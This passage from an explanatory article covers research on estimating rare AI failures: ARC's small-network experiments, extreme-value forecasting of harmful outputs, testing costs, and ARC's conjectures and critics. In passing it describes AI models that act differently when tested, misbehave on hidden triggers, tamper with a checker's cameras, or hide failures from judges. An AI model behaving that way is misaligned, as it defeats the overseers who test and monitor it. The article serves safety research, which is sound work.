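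The smallest of the three that ARC describes has 10 parameters and two neurons, and reads two numbers, x and then y. In an ideal version, the neurons end up holding max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y), so whichever one is active shows which number is smaller. The trained network's weights differ slightly from the ideal. Its output is made of linear pieces, and ARC showed that in most of them it always chooses correctly. In the others, it in effect compares x with a multiple of y that is wrong by about one part in 2¹¹. It therefore fails only in two thin wedges next to the line x = y. Their angles add up to about 1/2¹¹ of a radian, so the error rate is

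1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000,

very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need 1.3 million runs to measure this rate to within 10%.

| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers read | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | far more efficient |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | about equally efficient |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | no competitive estimate |

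Checking every linear piece of the 32-parameter network would already have taken too much work, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to skip many of the checks. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so this approach is infeasible for sequences of ten numbers.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC instead looked for neurons with a recognisable purpose. It found five that approximately track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one of the recent numbers. Leaving numbers out is useful for this task because the second-largest number is the largest one left after the maximum is removed. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other eleven neurons have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and the approximation errors grow as the description covers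 more complex neurons.

The limit for explanations good enough to compete with sampling therefore lies somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters. Sampling is hard to match here because it takes so little computation. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 3,000 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 30 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Those runs measure the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling with a deduced estimate would be a major research breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection. A method must also do well on average over many similar networks, since an estimate for one network could be right by luck.

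Mikewins, a LessWrong commenter affiliated with ARC, is more hopeful about simple networks like these and guesses that many are not much harder to analyse than random ones. Mikewins thinks an algorithm that works for every trained network must be harder to find, because it would also have to work for networks with hardly any training.

### Forecasting failures from the highest scores

Testing works on far larger networks than these, but a small test usually misses the rare failures that will appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues, offers the best solution so far. A query that has not yet produced a harmful answer may still have some probability of doing so, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. These probabilities vary between queries, and how the highest ones increase with the size of the test gives information about untried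 queries.

Let p be a query's elicitation probability and define its score as ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line once ψ is high enough:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The score that one query in n exceeds is the value at which S(ψ) = 1/n, so it is −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this back into a probability gives

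−ln pₙ = C·n^(−c),

where c = −1/a and C = exp(b/a). Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution with this kind of tail.

Suppose the fitted line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. The table shows a forecast based on 1,000 test queries.

| Queries | −ln p | Highest expected elicitation probability |
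|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on Claude models, with queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler log-normal method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores ψ. But 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72% of the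 time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a separate experiment, they varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. When no test instruction made such an option the more likely choice, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude.

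These forecasts required a more informative measurement for each query than "harmful" or "not harmful". In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used the model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single run to calculate. This measurement misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, they generated at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability in that experiment were wrong by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average.

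Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. From 30% of 7,725 reworded questions, they accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This tested their estimates more than it tested long-range forecasting, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The split was also random, so rewordings of the same question could appear in both sets.

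### When the tail changes shape

The forecast relies on the tail keeping its shape beyond the largest test. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would have to cover six orders of magnitude, using a line determined by ten points.

Training can produce exceptions that break this assumption. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that always makes a model misbehave, and the other queries follow the table above. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no such phrase, in which case its ten highest scores would give the same line as before. The forecast for a million queries would then be a highest elicitation probability of 1 in 160, but there would be a 63% chance that at least one of those queries contained the phrase and had an elicitation probability of 1.

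Like any test, the method also assumes that the queries a model receives in use resemble those tested. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would change the distribution of queries after the test.

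## Overseeing much larger AI models

A developer who doesn't want to trust a forecast can run the larger test instead. How much computation this takes depends on how rare the failures are and how long the model's tasks are.

### What testing would cost

A language model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses on that token. Suppose a model has 10¹² active parameters and a typical task takes 100,000 tokens. Both figures are assumptions, because developers seldom publish them for their leading models. One task then takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the rule of three gives the number of failure-free runs needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a chosen limit.

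The table compares the total with the training of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and was the largest known training run in mid-2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. The prices assume $1.84 per run, the average in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 AI agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs | FLOPs | Compared with training Grok 4 | Price |
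|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 × 10²⁰ | a millionth | $5,500 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 × 10²³ | 0.1% | $5.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6 × 10²⁶ | 120% | $5.5 billion |

Testing costs vary greatly. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one frontier model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. In a separate comparison, the most expensive agent set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

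The one-in-a-billion test is physically possible. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data center could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. If that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the test would occupy the data center for up to six weeks. Lee expected the largest site at the end of 2027 to complete over 225 such runs a month, which would reduce the time to about four days. Both times assume that the chips work as efficiently when generating text as they do in training, which is optimistic.

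A larger model doesn't make testing less affordable relative to training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training data, so N active parameters and D tokens take 6·N·D operations. A test that bounds the failure rate at p, with tasks of L tokens, takes 3/p runs of 2·N·L operations, or 6·N·L/p. Dividing the cost of the test by the cost of training gives

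L/(p·D).

The model's size N cancels out. With tasks of 100,000 tokens and a target failure rate of one in a billion, the test takes as much computation as training if the model is trained on D = 10¹⁴ tokens. If developers train on more data, testing for the same failure rate takes less computation relative to training.

Longer tasks and wider use, however, make testing more expensive. At the same price per token, a test run that uses 100 million tokens costs a thousand times as much as one that uses 100,000. A model that performs more tasks also needs a lower failure rate, which takes more runs to verify.

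Testing also requires judging each run. ARC imagines a "catastrophe detector" made of several AI models that investigate each output carefully, which might take much longer than producing the output. The detector may also miss failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that an auditor who knows what share of failures an audit catches can correct for the failures it misses, at least when failures are numerous. If an audit catches 25% of failures and finds 1,000, there were about 4,000. If the share is unknown, the audit gives only an upper limit on how well the model behaves. Finally, samples are misleading if a model behaves differently when tested, as in Hilton's example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

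### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to train models against an estimate of how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. One program would search for kinds of input on which the estimate is high, and training would then change the model to lower it. If the estimate comes from sampling, this stops working once catastrophes become too rare to appear in the samples. ARC expects to do better than sampling on the basis of a 2025 conjecture, the matching sampling principle.

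Let M be a type of network, θ its weights and M(c, x) its output, where the input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The principle is that every M has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, that helps G estimate the average of M(c, x) over random x. For any tolerance ε, G takes at most a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network, and

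average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ ε² × average variance of M(c, x),

where both averages are over random contexts c. G must also be mechanistic, deducing its estimate from θ and π.

Sampling with 1/ε² runs would give exactly the error on the right, so G must be at least as accurate on average as sampling, given about the same amount of time.

ARC added the context because, without it, π could contain the network's average output and G could just copy it. A context of 100 bits creates about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many for π to list, so π has to contain information about the network that helps with most of them. The guarantee holds only on average over contexts because a context could encode any program, and π cannot explain every program in advance.

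For a model with a trillion weights, the explanation could contain trillions of numbers. ARC expects G to use the explanation, but does not expect people to understand it.

An explanation is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that observes the same training run and writes the explanation π in at most a constant times the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

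The explaining algorithm may need to track training from the start. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC says that if a network's weights were that obscure, studying them after training would be hopeless. A developer who wanted to build on an existing model might therefore have to train a new one from scratch.

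G also has to accept the explanation without verifying it. In principle, a training process could try many sets of weights and keep one whose average was unusual by chance. The explaining algorithm could report this average but give no short reason for it. ARC thinks that verifying such claims would require multiplying G's time limit by the length of θ, or about a trillion for a trillion weights, and does not expect that to be feasible.

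### Why matching is not enough for rare events

Some networks contain parts with no pattern to exploit, where an estimator can only check cases one by one, so ARC asks G only to match sampling in general. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

For rare catastrophes, the argument depends entirely on this further step, because an estimator can match sampling's squared error and still give no warning. When an event is too rare to appear in the samples, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than sampling. With time for 10,000 runs and a catastrophe rate of one in a billion, its squared error is 100,000 times smaller than the principle allows.

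### The instances ARC has solved

ARC has algorithms that match sampling on several problems with random parameters. These algorithms don't need an explanation of the parameters, which have no structure learned from training.

One problem is to find what share of random points in n dimensions lies on the chosen side of each of k random flat boundaries through the origin. This share is also the probability that all k neurons in a random ReLU layer are active. ARC's algorithm adds the boundaries one at a time. After adding each one, it replaces the function that marks the remaining region with the best polynomial approximation of limited degree.

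A random point's positions relative to two boundaries are normal variables with correlation r. The function that is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise is roughly 0.5 + 0.399·z, so the share of points on the chosen side of both boundaries is roughly 0.25 + 0.159·r. For r = 0.1, which is typical in 100 dimensions, this gives 0.26592. The exact share is 0.26594, and sampling would need about 275 million points to be as accurate. For k boundaries in n dimensions, ARC's algorithm takes on the order of k·(log 1/ε)²/ε² operations to reach an error of ε, compared with k·n/ε² for sampling.

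ARC has also solved a version with random logical formulas. Each clause contains three variables and fails on one of their eight possible settings. If k clauses have no variables in common, they all hold on (7/8)ᵏ of inputs, which is 76.6% for two clauses. If two clauses share a variable, they both hold on 78.1% of inputs when the same value of that variable satisfies both, and on 75% when opposite values do. An estimator has to keep track of many such overlaps without examining every combination. ARC now has two algorithms that do this and roughly match sampling.

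The third success means much less. In 2025 ARC listed estimating the permanent of a matrix with random +1 and −1 entries among its solved problems, but in 2026 it called matching sampling on this problem trivial. The permanent is a sum of n! products, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Any two are uncorrelated, so they almost cancel out. For n = 20, their average is typically about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ from zero. Averaging a million sampled products gives a typical error of 0.001, so guessing zero is far more accurate. When the entries are randomly 0 or 1, the products don't cancel out, and ARC's method still does worse than sampling.

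The most substantial success is with wide random networks, although sampling did better on the deep ones in ARC's contest. By late 2025, ARC had no solution for trained networks in general. It had come closest with a network that has one very wide hidden layer and trains only its last set of weights. Cumulant propagation does not work for this network because training can make the high-order cumulants the largest ones. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and stores the polynomial's coefficients in π. The average output then depends on an infinite sum over combinations of these coefficients, and ARC had only partly worked out how to calculate that sum fast enough.

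ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The inductive step has to deal with what training adds, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The principle assumes that if a network's average output differs from what a simple calculation predicts, some structure with a short description explains the difference. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a related belief precisely enough to be true or false. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

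ARC's conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never give two inputs the same output. Suppose such a circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If outputs were random, the expected number of these inputs whose outputs also end in n zeros would be 2ⁿ, and the chance of none would be about e to the power −2ⁿ. For a 30-bit circuit, where n is 10, the expected number is 1,024 and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

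Some circuits do have this property. If a circuit reverses every bit, an input ending in zeros produces an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that an efficient checking program exists with two features:

- For every circuit that has the property, some explanation of polynomial length makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that whenever a circuit never produces some output, there is a short proof that it never does. ARC's weaker version allows explanations that are not proofs and can accompany a false claim. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Whether there is a match then depends only on the other 2n bits. They have 2ⁿ settings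 that end in n zeros, and each gives a match with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of matching settings is therefore 1, and about 37% of such circuits have none by chance. The program has to accept those, and the only available explanation is that their first n bits are untouched. The same is true of the other 63%, so the program will also accept many of them.

There is little evidence for the conjecture so far. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that small circuits with the property had a very obvious structure that produced it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that a further assumption would strengthen the conjecture, but it doesn't provide evidence that the conjecture is true. Hilton has clarified that small coincidences need no reason. If about a thousand simple possibilities each have a 1% chance, around ten should occur by luck.

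The Hadamard conjecture is a possible counterexample from ordinary mathematics. It concerns square tables of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect such tables to exist for every size divisible by four, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for this. ARC therefore has to believe that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation.

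ARC says that if its conjecture turned out to be false for a substantive reason, it might stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. It also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives the plan limited support. A polynomial length could be the cube of the circuit's size, which is 10³⁶ for a circuit with a trillion gates. ARC thinks explanations only slightly longer than the circuit are probably enough, but this is a further guess. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanations.

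### Facts a network has simply learned

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had become very sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he puts the chance that the full plan works at about zero, whereas his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. His greatest worry is what he calls empirical regularities. For example, a language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama", but nothing inside the model explains why Barack Obama became famous. Anyone explaining the prediction has to take this as a fact about the training data. But if they may also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as a plain fact, their explanation cannot reveal whether the model behaves well only to gain power later.

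Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position and now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to deduce how much less likely a chess program is to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about an unknown source of data may go unexplained, preferably simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack" rather than claims like "This model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

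Matolcsi also doubts that an explaining algorithm could use its limited effort well. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. An algorithm that rewards deeper explanations might use up its effort rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never learned, before it reached anything about deception. Christiano answers that π should describe everything training has put into the model, and that G can work out unstructured details when a question requires them, so nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. A very specific question may still need its own extra advice.

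These answers make ARC's claims easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a computational task by calling the behaviour a brute fact. They also give ARC more to do, as Christiano acknowledges, because it now needs a complete account of what a model has learned. The largest AlgZoo network for which ARC has described an estimate that is as good as sampling has 32 parameters.

Much of what an AI agent achieves also depends on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or the people it talks to, so an explanation of its success has to include facts about them. ARC would have a program learn these facts from data, much as the agent does. Christiano admits that someone must then choose which facts to learn, so the problem of limited effort returns in this part of the plan. He also says that ARC's methods don't guarantee the safety of any new AI the agent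 builds.

### What counts as mechanistic

The matching sampling principle is not yet a mathematical statement, because ARC has no definition of "mechanistic". If G didn't have to be mechanistic, it could run the network on random inputs, and the principle would be trivially true.

ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule applies to the whole network, to individual neurons, and to any other object derived from the network. An estimator may still pick cases at random to examine closely, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them to the others.

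ARC also describes a looser approach, dividing a model into pieces that are too simple to be deceptive and cannot work together to deceive. Single neurons are simple enough, but examining them one at a time would miss a deception that depends on many of them interacting. ARC says its researchers agree well enough about particular cases for this informal rule to guide their work. An outsider would need a more precise statement to prove or disprove the principle.

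### Unknown inputs and undefined catastrophes

The principle assumes that inputs come from a known distribution, but no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. ARC accepts that some facts, such as how many users want help with homework, can only come from data. It considers relying on data for these facts safe because nobody has shaped the world's data to look good to a model's developers, whereas training may have shaped the model that way. It plans to fit a distribution to the data and then analyse the model on that distribution.

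Suppose a system's input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but only the standard deviation is known. The system fails when the input exceeds 3, which happens 0.135% of the time. With 10,000 observed inputs, counting failures gives a typical relative error of 27%. Estimating the mean and calculating the failure rate from it gives an error of 3.3%, which counting could match only with almost 70 times as many inputs. But if extreme inputs are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the calculated rate could be far too low, and the other inputs might not reveal the problem. ARC says it has spent very little time on such problems.

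A generative model could turn random noise into realistic inputs, which would make their distribution mathematically exact. But ARC would then have to explain the generative model, and developers train such models on real data. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Hilton conceded that no realistic use of ARC's methods can avoid the problem.

Some dangerous inputs are also impossible to generate. ARC gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The inputs a tester could sample would almost never contain those factors. ARC therefore wants its estimators to work on input distributions that nobody can sample from.

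The plan also requires an exact definition of a catastrophe. The definition can be slow to compute, so one option is to have a weaker but trusted model spend a long time checking each action. A smarter model might still deceive this checker. ARC proposes to work out why the checker normally reports that actions are safe, then flag any action that passes for a different reason. For example, if an AI guards a diamond, the cameras should show the diamond because it is there, not because the AI has tampered with them. One ARC researcher admits having no idea how this would work in detail and suspects that colleagues don't either. The same researcher thinks the most neglected part of ARC's programme is the question of what to align a model to.

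### Partial tools that watch the model in use

Almost all other interpretability researchers have a less ambitious goal than ARC. They try to partially explain a network in terms people can understand. ARC gives the example of sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic's interpretability team has used to pick out features in a model's activations. Developers could use tools like these to monitor a model while it works.

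A monitor of this kind avoids the enormous test because it examines the model's actual work instead of predicting it. The computation it needs grows in proportion to use. Suppose a model performs a billion tasks and fails on one in a million, or 1,000 in total. A monitor that catches 90% of these failures misses 100. If it also flags one harmless task in a thousand, it raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. People or automated systems have to sort through the alarms quickly enough to prevent irreversible harm.

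A monitor can be useful without a full explanation of the model, but developers need to know what share of failures it catches. They can measure this on failures they create deliberately, but real failures may look different. ARC's approach would in principle avoid this problem by estimating the failure rate without needing to observe a failure, but it doesn't yet work on any large trained model.

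### Testing smaller models and extrapolating

Developers could also test a series of smaller models and extend the trend to a larger one. Suppose they have models with 10⁹, 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ active parameters and want to predict the failure rate of one with 10¹². Running the same number of tasks on each of the three smaller models takes 11% as much computation in total as running them on the model with 10¹² parameters. Leaving out the model with 10¹¹ parameters reduces this to 1.1%, but developers then have to extend the trend over a hundredfold increase in size instead of a tenfold one.

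Testing smaller models reduces the compute needed for each run, but not the number of runs. Measuring a failure rate of one in a billion takes billions of runs at any model size, unless the developers also extrapolate from common failures to rare ones. The extreme-value forecasts extrapolate this way for a single model. Combining them with extrapolation from small models to large ones would require both trends to continue beyond the tested range.

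The trend across sizes can also be misleading if larger models hide their failures better. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a thousand at every size, but the judges catch 90% of the smallest model's failures and only 30% of the largest one's. The measured rate would fall by two-thirds, and the larger models would appear safer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* offers a correction only for a known detection rate, so the developers would have to measure that rate at each size and also extrapolate it to the model they have not yet built.
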